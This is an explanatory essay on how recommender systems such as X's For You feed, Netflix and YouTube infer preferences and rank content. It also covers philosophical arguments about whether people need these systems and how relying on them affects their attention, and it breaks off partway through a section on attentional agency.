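# Recommender systems and human attention: how they model preferences and what relying on them does to users

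## What recommender systems are and why attention has to be allocated

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large set of items, which ones to show a given person and in what order. Most large platforms for video, music, news, shopping and social media use one. Suppose someone opens YouTube on a twenty-minute bus ride. The site holds billions of videos, but her phone screen has room for only two or three thumbnails. She hasn't typed anything, so the recommender system selects which video appears at the top. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical study of how such software affects people's sense of who they are, describes recommender systems as the engines that determine what users see first and next.

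Far more material exists than anyone can look at. YouTube says that people upload more than 20 million videos to it a day. Watching one second of each would take a person about 231 days. The research firm Omdia counted 29 billion videos on the site at the end of 2025, or some 280,000 years of footage, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). The top 1 percent of videos account for 91 percent of viewing time, so the real choice is much smaller than the total, but 1 percent of 29 billion is still 290 million videos. Recommendation is partly responsible for this concentration, since a video that the software never shows has little chance of finding viewers.

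People's time is limited. Adults in the United States and Britain spend an average of 1 hour 46 minutes a day on social media and 1 hour 35 minutes on YouTube, according to Ampere Analysis figures reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Some of this time overlaps because people scroll with the television on. Worldwide, the typical internet user spends more than two and a half hours a day on social and video platforms, according to AAP's *Digital 2026*. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta own the services that take up more than half of all time online in Britain. The choices of a few engineering teams therefore reach many people. These figures are best read as upper limits on the time that recommender systems direct, because they also include messages to friends and videos that people went looking for.

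### Simon's argument about scarce attention

The economist Herbert Simon described the problem of scarce attention in 1971, when the surplus of information consisted of newspapers, mail and photocopies. His essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints at length, opens with an analogy to rabbits. Rabbits multiply and eat lettuce, so a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information uses up attention in the same way, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people have to allocate the attention they have.

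Simon concluded from this that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. He suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. Adding another source of information, even a good one, can therefore make matters worse. A computer or a new department reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out. Simon judged a manager's information system by how much it reduced the time the manager had to spend receiving information.

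A recommender system easily meets the requirement to take in more than it gives out, since it selects a dozen items from billions, but it is much less clear whether it saves time. Social media platforms typically score each item by how engaging they predict it will be, as Brown explains, and the time a user is likely to spend on an item can count in its favor. A feed built this way spares the woman on the bus the work of searching but may still take up more of her evening than she intended. Simon's argument supports the need for some filter but leaves open who should run it and what it should aim for. Simon also thought that, even without machinery, ordinary common sense already protected people from the worst of their information environment, through rules of thumb such as never signing anything in front of a salesman.

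The scarcity would remain even if people had unlimited free time, because attention is selective. A person can be dimly aware of many things but can focus on only a few. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, point out that acting well depends on focusing on the right ones, since someone who ignores the clock will miss a three o'clock meeting. Attention can be involuntary, as when an alarm grabs it, or deliberate, as when someone listens for a particular sound. Feeds involve both, since a lurid thumbnail can catch the eye of a person who opened the app to find a lecture. Schuster and Lazar also claim that recommender systems are now necessary for effective agency, which is a much stronger thesis than Simon's and needs its own defense.

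### What counts as a recommender system

Recommender systems most resemble search engines, but they can act without a query. For example, a reader can't search for a news event she hasn't heard of, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024). They add that search results tend to be much less personalized than recommendations, meaning that they depend less on data about the individual user. The distinction isn't sharp, since someone may ask an audio app for a politics podcast and get suggestions that reflect her past listening.

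With a subscription, such as to a newsletter, the user picks a source once and then receives whatever it publishes. A newspaper editor selects individual items but produces one front page for all readers. A recommender system also selects individual items, but it can produce a different front page for each person.

Content moderation determines what may appear on a platform by removing or flagging posts that break the rules on, for example, obscenity or copyright. Ranking then orders the remaining posts. The two can have similar effects for the poster, because hardly anyone sees a post five hundred places down the feed.

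Advertising is harder to separate from recommendation. Stray and colleagues include ad targeting among the uses of recommender systems. Brown also counts targeted ads as recommendations, but notes that platforms deliver them with different algorithms from those that select other users' posts for the feed. Advertisers also pay to have their ads shown, and their interest in showing an ad differs from the viewer's interest in seeing it. Here, "recommender system" therefore means the software that orders unpaid items, unless advertising is mentioned explicitly.

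Social media is a major application of recommender systems, but a social network also has comments, private messages and visible counts of likes, any of which could affect its users. If people feel happier after giving up Facebook for a month, the ranking software may account for much of the effect or very little, because they gave up the whole product.

### From newsgroups to TikTok

The earliest recommender systems helped people manage large volumes of email and discussion posts. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) described an experimental system at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto for managing a stream of incoming electronic documents, in which one reader's reactions could help another decide what to open. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) brought the idea to Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion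 groups. Usenet readers already had text search and "kill files", which hid every article whose subject or author a user had listed, but *GroupLens* added a filter that needed no such list. Readers scored articles they had read, and servers predicted their scores for unread ones by assuming that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again. A later *GroupLens* paper explains that the method suited Usenet because there was too much to read and its value varied from person to person. A beginner's question about programming, for example, may help another beginner and bore an expert. In 2006 Netflix launched the Netflix Prize, a public contest offering $1 million to the first team to cut the error of its film-rating predictions by 10 percent, and a team won it in 2009. Social networks, meanwhile, had started by showing posts from the accounts a person followed. Facebook, Twitter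 and Instagram began ordering those posts by predicted interest. TikTok then built its main feed from everything posted on the platform, whether or not the user followed the account, and its competitors moved in the same direction.

### What a person wants, and how software can tell

Netflix customers gave films star ratings, but few people rate each fifteen-second clip, so a modern system relies on engagement, which is recorded behavior toward an item, such as clicking, watching, liking, replying or sharing. Klimashevskaia, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Recommender Systems*, separates explicit feedback, such as ratings and likes, from implicit feedback, such as browsing history. The difference is whether the user meant to communicate something. Users know they are expressing a view when they press "like", but they may linger over a picture of a car crash without having one.

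Suppose the woman on the bus watches a video about a celebrity divorce to the end and skips a lecture on Roman history. Her revealed preference, which is what an observer would infer from her behavior, is for gossip. Her stated preference is what she says when asked, and she may well say she would like more history. She may also have a second-order preference, which is a preference about her own preferences, such as wishing she didn't enjoy gossip. Brown takes the idea of second-order preferences from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and illustrates it with a lawyer who chose the profession to please her parents. The lawyer wants to practice law enough to turn up each morning, but on reflection she does not endorse that desire, and she truly wants to paint. Similarly, a smoker may crave a cigarette and wish to lose the craving.

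All three are imperfect guides to what is good for her. Her click depended on which videos the app offered, how their thumbnails looked and how tired she was. Her survey answer may partly reflect a wish to seem cultured. A plain request for "less gossip" is ambiguous in a way that matters for the design of these systems. If gossip bores her and the software has predicted her interests wrongly, better prediction will fix the problem. But if the software is right that she will click on gossip, and she wants to see less of it anyway, predicting her clicks more accurately would make the recommendations worse by her own standards.

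Two kinds of feed come up repeatedly in the research. An algorithmic feed is a stream of posts that a recommender system selects and orders. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Newest-first is also a rule for allocating attention, and a fairly crude one, so the chronological feed is not a natural state that the algorithm disrupts. It favors whoever posts most often and whoever posted just before the user opened the app. A user may miss a cousin's overnight announcement of a birth because a news outlet has posted every ten minutes since.

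Moving someone from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one changes the order of the posts, and it can also remove posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. If an experiment finds a difference between users of the two feeds, it may come from either change.

### Reading the evidence

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of algorithmic feeds are lonelier than light users. The feeds may have made them lonely, lonely people may scroll more, or a third factor, such as losing a job, may lead to both. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to one of two feeds, so the groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference. But experiments answer narrower questions. A six-week experiment can't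 measure the effect of ten years of use, and changing the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't show what would happen if the people around them switched too.

Researchers usually give the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another on an outcome. This lets them compare outcomes measured on different scales, such as mood and political hostility. Many of the effects in this field are around 0.1 SD or smaller. On a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 100 where people's scores have an SD of 20, an effect of 0.1 SD is a change of 2 points, which is probably too small to notice in a friend. If scores follow the usual bell curve, it would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

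An effect of 0.1 SD can still matter across a population. Suppose a clinic treats anyone whose distress is in the top 5 percent, which is 50,000 people out of every million. If everyone's distress rises by 0.1 SD, about 61,000 people pass the same threshold. The average can also hide different patterns, because a 0.1 SD change may mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in ten moved by a full SD and the rest did not change. Small effects are also hard to detect. By the standard calculation, an experiment needs roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD. A study with 100 people per group that finds nothing has therefore ruled out large effects but provides very little evidence about small ones.

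These tools let us take up two questions. The first is how much people need recommender systems to find what matters to them, given that search, subscriptions, editors and friends also filter information. The second is how people are affected by relying on these systems, meaning that they let the software choose what they attend to. People often run the two questions together, but whether someone needs a system doesn't determine whether it harms them.

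## How deployed systems infer preferences and rank content

To choose a video for someone, a recommender system has to estimate how they would respond to videos they have never seen. Engineers describe their methods in published papers, and one large platform, X, also publishes much of its code. An outsider can follow the calculation almost line by line from these sources, but it is harder to tell from them whether the recommendations suit users.

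### Matrix factorization

For its prize competition, Netflix gave contestants about 100 million ratings from some 480,000 customers on 17,770 films. A table with a cell for each customer's rating of each film would have 8.5 billion cells, almost 99 percent of them blank. The contestants had to predict the missing ratings, and matrix factorization became the best-known way of doing this. Yehuda Koren, Robert Bell and Chris Volinsky, who were on the winning team, explain the method in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009).

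The method gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = average rating + user offset + item offset + (user embedding · item embedding)

The average covers every rating in the data. The user offset is how far this person's ratings tend to fall above or below that average, and the item offset is the same for the film's ratings. The dot means multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding the results, which gives a high score when they match.

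Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and a user's is (1.0, 0.2). A courtroom drama with the embedding (0.9, 0.1) gets 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92. A slapstick comedy with (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.28, so the drama is the better match. But the offsets can reverse the order. If the average rating is 3.6 stars, the user rates 0.2 below average, and the drama's offset is 0.1, the formula predicts 4.42 stars for the drama. If the comedy has an offset of 0.9 because nearly everyone loves it, the formula predicts 4.58. A system that ranked by predicted rating would show her the comedy first, mostly because other people like it.

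Nobody tells the software that one number stands for courtroom scenes and another for pratfalls. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

sum over known ratings of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all offsets and embedding numbers)

The part before the plus sign is the prediction error. The part after it penalizes large numbers, and engineers set the strength of the penalty, λ. Without the penalty, a customer who had rated three films could end up with an extreme embedding that fitted those three ratings perfectly but predicted the customer's other ratings badly.

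The model learns through many small adjustments. Suppose the user watches the drama, and her rating implies a match of 0.50 where the model had predicted 0.92. The error is −0.42. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty and the offsets, the update moves her embedding to about (0.96, 0.20) and the drama's to about (0.86, 0.09). Their product is now 0.84, only slightly closer to 0.50. The drama's new embedding also changes its predicted rating for everyone else, so one customer's rating can affect another's recommendations even if the two have no films in common.

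After training, people can sometimes recognize what a number in an embedding represents, such as how serious a film is, but often they can't. In either case, the embedding summarizes patterns in ratings, and "she likes courtroom dramas" is an observer's interpretation of it. Two people who rate the same films highly get similar embeddings even if one watches for the acting and the other for the legal arguments.

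### From ratings to watch time

Recommender systems have much more data on users' behavior than on their ratings, but behavior doesn't clearly show what users dislike. A customer who gives a film one star disliked it, but one who never watched it may have disliked the look of it or may not know it exists.

In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky proposed a way to infer preferences from viewing records, using data from about 300,000 television set-top boxes. They gave each household a preference for each program, set to 1 if the household watched it and 0 if it didn't. They also gave each preference a confidence of 1 + 40 × the number of times the household watched the program, so a single full viewing gets a confidence of 41 and an unwatched program gets 1. Training fits embeddings to all the preferences, including the zeros, and multiplies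 each squared error by its confidence. Unwatched programs are therefore treated as unwanted, but their low confidence means that evidence from other viewing can easily outweigh that assumption. The researchers also gave less weight to later programs in a run on the same channel, because the household may have just left the television on.

Video sites had another problem with ranking by clicks, which often promoted videos with misleading thumbnails that people opened and abandoned. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, 2016) describes YouTube's solution, a model that ranked videos by how long people were predicted to watch per showing. For example, if 30 of every 100 people shown a video titled "You won't BELIEVE what he found" click on it and leave after 10 seconds, it averages 3 seconds of watch time per showing. A lecture that 5 in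 100 open and watch for ten minutes averages 30 seconds, so it ranks higher by watch time despite getting fewer clicks.

Watch time has its own bias toward longer videos, since someone who gives up halfway through a twenty-minute video has watched for ten times as long as someone who finished a one-minute clip. Platforms are still revising the measure. In October 2026 Elon Musk said X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

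### One request through X's For You feed

X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its current For You feed on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The official repository is on GitHub at xai-org/x-algorithm, and X has updated it several times. The description below draws on the documentation that X (2026) issued with the May 15 version. The more detailed numbers come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August version.

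When a user opens X, the software fetches their recent engagement history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then begins candidate generation, which narrows the whole stock of posts to a smaller set for scoring. JOPR puts the size of that set at a few thousand posts.

Some candidates come from accounts she follows. A component named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and can look them up in under a millisecond. Other candidates come from everyone else on the platform, and X finds these with a two-tower model, a pair of neural networks. The user tower turns her history into an embedding, and the candidate tower turns each post into an embedding of the same length. The software takes the dot product of the two, as in matrix factorization, and keeps the posts with the highest products.

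The way recommender systems produce embeddings has changed since the Netflix Prize. Basic matrix factorization stores one embedding, a list of numbers, for each user and keeps it fixed until the next round of training. A user tower can recompute the embedding between rounds. X's version combines a stored embedding for each user with their recent actions, so liking five posts about volcanoes in the morning can change a user's candidate posts by lunchtime.

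The split into two towers also makes the search fast. A post's embedding doesn't depend on who is looking, so X can compute it in advance and use it for everybody. When the woman opens the app, the software only has to compute her own embedding and find the posts whose embeddings are closest to it. But the model combines her history with the post only in that last multiplication, so it can't compare a post with one particular reply she wrote yesterday. That comparison requires a slower model, which X can run on only a few thousand posts, not all of them.

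Before that happens, filters remove duplicates, old posts, her own posts, posts she has already seen, subscriber-only posts she can't open, and posts from accounts or with keywords she has muted. These filters follow her instructions more literally than any other part of the process. If she mutes the word "election", the software drops posts that contain it, regardless of her predicted interest in them.

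The remaining posts go to the ranking model. This is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. A transformer processes a sequence and lets each element draw on the others. X's model takes in the sequence of her past actions together with a candidate post, and estimates the probability of each thing she might do with the post. The May documentation lists fifteen:

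- like, reply, repost, quote or share it
- click on it, open the author's profile, expand a photo or watch the video
- linger over it, or follow the author
- mark it "not interested", mute the author, block the author or report the post

JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August code, with separate ones for actions such as sending a post in a private message and copying its link. In both versions, the software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. The weights are positive for welcome actions and negative for muting, blocking and reporting.

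The system then reduces some posts' total scores. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the highest-scoring one keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 percent, the one after that 43.75 percent, and so on toward a floor of 25 percent. Posts from accounts she doesn't follow keep 75 percent of their score. Suppose a friend's three posts score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and a stranger's post scores 0.6. After the reductions, the friend's posts have 1.0, 0.56 and 0.35, and the stranger's has 0.45, which moves it from fourth to third.

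The software picks the top 50 posts and runs a last check for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. About 35 then appear in her feed, and the extras fill any gaps left by removals. The check is stricter for posts from people she doesn't follow. JOPR found that 26 of the check's rules don't apply when the viewer follows the author. A spam detector tuned to catch nearly all spam also catches innocent posts, and losing one matters less when it is an unrequested suggestion than when it comes from someone she follows.

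X's documentation says that the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. This is a fair description of how the model makes its predictions, because engineers no longer specify, for example, that a post with a photo should get a bonus. But it is misleading about the feed as a whole, because people at X chose the 62.5 percent, the 75 percent and every weight in the sum.

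### Why X scores each post on its own

X lets its transformer use the user's history when scoring a candidate post, but blocks it from comparing the candidates with one another. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on which other posts are in its batch, which X says makes scores consistent and reusable. Without this restriction, a post about a rail strike could score 0.40 in a batch of dull posts and 0.31 in a batch containing a better report on the same strike. Its place in the feed would then partly depend on how the software had divided the posts into batches.

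Independent scores also reduce computation because they can be reused. According to JOPR, X stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes. If a user refreshes her feed within that time and at least 500 of them are available, the software reuses their scores instead of running the model again. The new feed may therefore look much like the old one.

Once a reader has seen the better of two similar reports, the other is worth less to her, but a model that scores each post alone can't account for this. X deals with repetition after scoring. It lowers the scores of posts by repeated authors and, in a further step, penalizes posts among roughly the top 150 that closely resemble one another. One setting controls how much weight variety gets relative to score. These corrections take little computation and address the most obvious kinds of sameness, but they don't estimate whether ten individually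 appealing posts make a good half hour.

### How the weights decide what wins

A model that predicted every action perfectly would still not produce a ranking, because someone has to decide how much a reply is worth compared with a like. Engineers call the formula that settles this a value model. Brown reproduces an illustrative one by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray, in which a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, while the probability that the post is clickbait has a weight of −10. Their formula has other terms, but these four are enough to show how it works. Take two posts with the following predictions:

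| | Like | Comment | Share | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Post A scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.35. Post B scores 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.45, so B ranks higher. If the company lowers the weight of a comment to 1 and of a share to 5, A scores 0.20 and B scores −0.05, so A ranks higher. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases; the order changes because the company now values comments and shares less.

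The clickbait term estimates what sort of post this is, while the other three predict what the user will do with it. Brown notes that platforms typically include such quality terms, and cites Thorburn and his co-authors, who say that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone. Feeds are therefore not pure engagement maximizers, though engagement predictions are still the core of the calculation.

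Companies rarely disclose their real ranking weights. Twitter's 2023 release was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called that code highly redacted because it came without the trained models or the data. The code released in January 2026 was less informative in one respect, because it left out the weights. Researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that it was of little use for understanding how X worked. The weights were still missing in May, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

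X published them on August 13, 2026, a date given by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Social Media Today listed the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block | −31 |
| "Not interested" | −43 |
| Mute | −59 |
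| Report | −234 |

The ranking formula gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. JOPR explains that these weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that the viewer will take that action. A 1-in-1,000 chance that the viewer will report a post lowers its score by 0.234 points, about as much as a 47 percent chance of a like raises it. Many users mistakenly divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

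According to the code's comments, the weights reflect how often each action occurs as well as how much X values it. People like posts far more often than they copy links, so a link-copying prediction needs a large weight to affect the order at all. If the chance of a like is 10 percent and the chance of a copied link is 0.25 percent, each contributes 0.05 points. The ranking therefore depends on both the weights and the probabilities.

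Some of the weights X uses to rank posts are easy to interpret. A predicted reply to an original post has a weight of 5, and X adds 15 if the two people follow each other, so a reply between mutual followers counts four times as much as one between other users. A predicted pause on a post has a weight of zero, but each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004, so about two minutes of viewing counts as much as a like predicted with certainty.

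X keeps changing the weights it uses to rank posts. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from early December 2026, Mick read the latest release as raising the penalty for "not interested" to −55.72, from −43.2 in August, and gave the weight of a like as 0.708, up from 0.5. In a weighted sum, only the proportions between the weights matter. By these figures, the penalty became slightly milder relative to likes, falling from about 86 times the weight of a like in August to about 79 times in December.

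Authors also adapt their posts to the weights. If replies increase a post's reach, authors have a reason to end with "Agree or disagree?" Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to X's description of the label, the ranking won't count their predicted replies, though one switch that controls this isn't in the public code. Every term in a value model gives authors a similar incentive to game it, and the company has to keep correcting for this.

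X's code is more open than that of any other large platform. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes an X executive who says that outsiders can run the ranker. They can check the arithmetic and see which signals enter the score, but they can't confirm that X's servers run exactly the published version. Researchers have to look at real feeds to learn what any given user is shown.

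### Recommenders that work like language models

X's ranking model is part of a wider change that accelerated in 2025 and 2026. Older systems described a user with hundreds of separate facts, such as her age or how many cooking videos she had opened that month. Newer ones process her history as a sequence, much as a language model processes a sentence, and learn to predict what comes next. The order matters because someone who watches a video on fixing a leaking tap and then one on water damage probably has a problem at home, which a count of two plumbing videos would not show.

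Netflix described its version in a 2025 engineering post, *Foundation Model for Personalized Recommendation*. The company had been maintaining many specialized models, such as one for the "Continue Watching" row and another for top picks, that learned from much the same data. To reduce this duplication, it built one large model that learns members' preferences from their long-term histories and passes what it has learned to the specialized models. The engineers compress the histories by merging adjacent actions, as language models merge letters into word fragments. Language models treat every word alike in training, but the engineers had to decide how much to value each action, because playing a five-minute trailer shouldn't count for as much as watching a whole film.

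A generative recommender produces the ID of the item to recommend, instead of scoring items from a list as a conventional system does. Ordinary video IDs are arbitrary, so a model could learn nothing from their digits. *PLUM* (2025), a paper about YouTube by Ruining He and colleagues at Google, instead uses "semantic IDs", which are short strings of codes derived from the content. Videos with similar content tend to share their opening codes. For example, the ID of a sourdough tutorial might start with a code for food, followed by one for bread and one that picks out that particular video. Three codes with a thousand options each allow a billion possible strings.

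The Google team took a language model that had learned from ordinary text, trained it further on these codes and on viewing histories, and then trained it to output the codes of the video a user would watch next. The model had learned how codes relate to content, so it could make reasonable predictions about videos that few people had watched. Matrix factorization is weakest in this case, since a film without ratings has no useful embedding.

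*OneRec* (2025), by Jiaxin Deng and colleagues at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, applies the idea to the whole process. Candidate generation and ranking normally run as separate stages, so a video dropped in the first is lost even if the second would have ranked it highly. *OneRec* replaces both with a single model that generates a short session of videos together, so each choice can take account of the ones before it. X's system can't do this because it scores each post in isolation. In Kuaishou's test on its main feed, watch time rose by 1.6 percent, a large gain for a mature platform.

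*OneRec* gives the weighted sum's job to a separate reward model. It trains this model to score generated sessions by predicted engagement, then adjusts the main model toward the sessions that score best. People still decide what the reward model should reward, but their decision is harder to see because it is spread across billions of learned numbers instead of written in a file as "reply: 5". The new design got people to watch 1.6 percent more, but watch time can't show whether they were glad they did.

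### What a record of behavior leaves out

These systems all learn from what people do, but people can do the same thing for very different reasons. Suppose a user spends two minutes on a post claiming that vaccines cause infertility. She may believe it, find it outrageous, or be a nurse who expects patients to ask about it. She may also have looked away from the screen. The system records 120 seconds in each case, and the next round of training treats all these cases alike.

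More data of the same sort doesn't remove this ambiguity. As with the celebrity gossip, the model may correctly predict that she will read another such post, but that doesn't show that she should get it.

Anger provides the best evidence that engagement doesn't always reflect what users want. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about a standard list of 19 personal values, including humility and hedonism. They then compared each user's For You feed with their feed of followed accounts. Users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, and X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with their values into the For You feed. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, argues that platforms misread angry engagement as a desire for more.

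That explanation fits the weights, since a furious reply earns a post as many points as a friendly one. But the comparison between feeds doesn't prove it. The For You feed also includes posts from strangers, who will tend to share a user's values less than the accounts she follows, even if anger has no effect on the ranking. A clash of values also doesn't show that she would rather not have seen the post, because some people open X for the arguments.

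Clicks and viewing times carry plenty of information about what someone will do next, or predictions based on them would fail, but they carry much less about whether the person endorses doing it. Brown concludes that behavioral signals are "uninformative" and that systems relying on them frustrate people's second-order desires, but "uninformative" is too strong. Some signals are better evidence of what people endorse. Pressing "not interested", for example, is hard to do by accident and its meaning is fairly clear, though few people press it. Some platforms also ask users directly through surveys.

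Click data also leaves out items that people never saw. A click suggests only that someone preferred a video to the few others on her screen, and it is weak evidence even of that, because people click more on whatever is at the top. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Netflix engineers, explains that a video's raw clicks depend on how good it is, where the software placed it and which people the software showed it to. A good documentary can look like a failure because a new model has put it in a bad position.

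A recommender that shows items mostly to people likely to click can correct for this by adding some randomness to what people see and recording the probability of each choice. Suppose Netflix has 1,000 viewers, of whom 100 are history enthusiasts. It shows a documentary about Rome to each enthusiast with a probability of 90 percent and to everyone else with a probability of 10 percent. Half of the enthusiasts who see it click, as do a tenth of the others, for a total of 54 clicks from 180 showings, or 30 percent. The correction divides each viewer's contribution by the probability that she would see the documentary, so each enthusiast who saw it counts as slightly more than one person and each other viewer who saw it counts as ten. The estimate falls to 14 percent, which is what Netflix would have found by showing the documentary to all 1,000 viewers.

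Guo and colleagues use the same method to estimate what would happen without a title. If Netflix removed the documentary, the software would put its next-best choice there, so the documentary's contribution is the difference between it and its replacement. The team checked their estimates against 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows of titles from the home page. The estimates accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the measured effects, so this part of the problem is partly solvable.

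Random showings can only help with items that have some chance of appearing. Netflix's engineers require at least 100 observations before they estimate the value of a row, and a title the software almost never selects won't reach such a threshold. X takes a similar approach to new posts. Its August code could lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed, which lets the system learn about posts it would otherwise have ranked too low to be seen. Without such measures, the lack of data on rarely shown items tends to persist, because a system that learns only from what it showed has no evidence that it should have shown something else.

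Even with perfect exploration, a recommender system could learn only how users respond to content on its own platform. If a woman spends ten minutes on X, an engineer could use the log to estimate how she would have responded to a different post in the same position. But the log doesn't record the novel in her bag, so the engineer couldn't tell from it whether she would have preferred to read that.

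## Philosophical arguments about needing recommenders and relying on them

Whether the woman on the bus would do better with her novel depends partly on how much she needs the feed. Schuster and Lazar write that the amount of information online has made recommender systems "not just useful but necessary for effective agency", meaning roughly that people can't pursue their aims well without them. If that is true, deleting the app is poor advice for someone who dislikes what her feed does to her.

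They state this claim in their introduction and don't argue for it at length. Later they give figures on use, for example that over 90 percent of people online regularly use social media and that the average internet user spends more than six and a half hours a day online. These figures show reliance, but people can rely heavily on things they could do without. The claim also doesn't specify what people would be unable to do without recommenders. They might need recommenders to use the internet at all, to use it efficiently, or to find things they didn't know to look for.

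### Necessary for what?

People don't need recommenders to use the internet. They can email a landlord, check a train time, read a newsletter and search for how to fix a tap without receiving a recommendation. They can even use social media this way, because Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, gives people a chronological feed.

A defender could reply that search engines are recommenders too, since they also filter and rank, and many now take the user's history into account. On that definition the claim is hard to deny, because nobody can read billions of pages in arbitrary order. But the claim then means only that people need some kind of ranking, which critics of algorithmic feeds can accept. Lazar (2024) similarly argues in *Lecture II* that saying algorithms "amplify" some posts assumes a baseline, and that no obvious one exists. Subscriptions, networks of friends and even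 a noticeboard outside a village shop also give some voices more reach than others.

Companies can also make recommenders necessary by removing the alternatives. If a video app opens on a recommended feed and offers no other way to browse, its users need the recommender, much as people need cars in a town without pavements. This need comes from the app's design much more than from the amount of information in the world, and the company could end it by adding a tab for browsing.

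The claim is much stronger if it is about efficiency. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, consider what users would lose if social platforms gave up algorithmic ranking and showed only subscriptions in chronological order. The main drawback is that each user would have to do all the sorting. Suppose someone follows 400 accounts that each post three times a day. At five seconds a post, reading all 1,200 would take 100 minutes. If she has only 20 minutes, she sees the latest fifth. If ten of the day's posts matter to her and they arrive at random times, she will see about two, so an algorithm that finds even half of the ten is a big improvement.

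A user with a chronological feed could mute reposts or sort accounts into lists, but Lazar and colleagues consider these tools coarse. Chronological order also makes conversation across time zones harder, because newer posts bury the questions that friends ask while the user is asleep. And it does little to help many people pay attention to the same thing at once, which a public discussion requires.

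Other filters can close part of this gap. If she knows that she wants her sister's posts, she can visit her sister's page. If she can describe what she wants, search will usually work better than a feed. A newspaper's morning summary condenses the news without using any data about her. The algorithm's advantage also depends on whether it finds the ten posts that matter to her, and a system that ranks by predicted engagement may find ten others. A recommender can still be very useful to someone with a crowded feed, but Schuster and Lazar explicitly claim more than that.

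The best argument that people need recommenders is probably that they help people discover things they wouldn't know to search for. Editors, newsletters and friends have always done this too, but editors have to choose items that suit many readers, and friends can only pass on what they have come across. Suppose a woman would enjoy a video about restoring old accordions, which would appeal to only one person in 50,000. No national newspaper will feature it, and her friends have probably never seen it. A recommender can still find it for her, because the few people who watched it also watched other things she likes. A friend, however, can tell her, "I know you hate horror, but try this," and explain why, whereas a system that predicts from her past behavior has little basis for that suggestion.

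Acting effectively rarely requires finding everything of value. Someone choosing a film for tonight needs only one good film, so it hardly matters if she overlooks 500 others. But missing a single item can sometimes matter a great deal, as when a patient with a rare disease never hears about the only support group for it. People need filters, and personalized recommenders are probably the best ones for obscure material and crowded feeds, but it doesn't follow that effective agency in general depends on them.

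### Measuring who controls attention

A system that finds things for a user also gives other people a way to reach her. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) proposes a way to measure how a platform divides control over her attention between her and them. It defines attentional agency as the ability to distribute one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. "Pull" measures how well a platform lets a user bring in what she values, and "push" measures how well it lets an advocate put things in front of her. An advocate might be an advertiser, an influencer or a public health agency.

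The value of a feed to the user is a weighted sum:

U = sum over positions of (attention paid to the position × value of the item there to the user)

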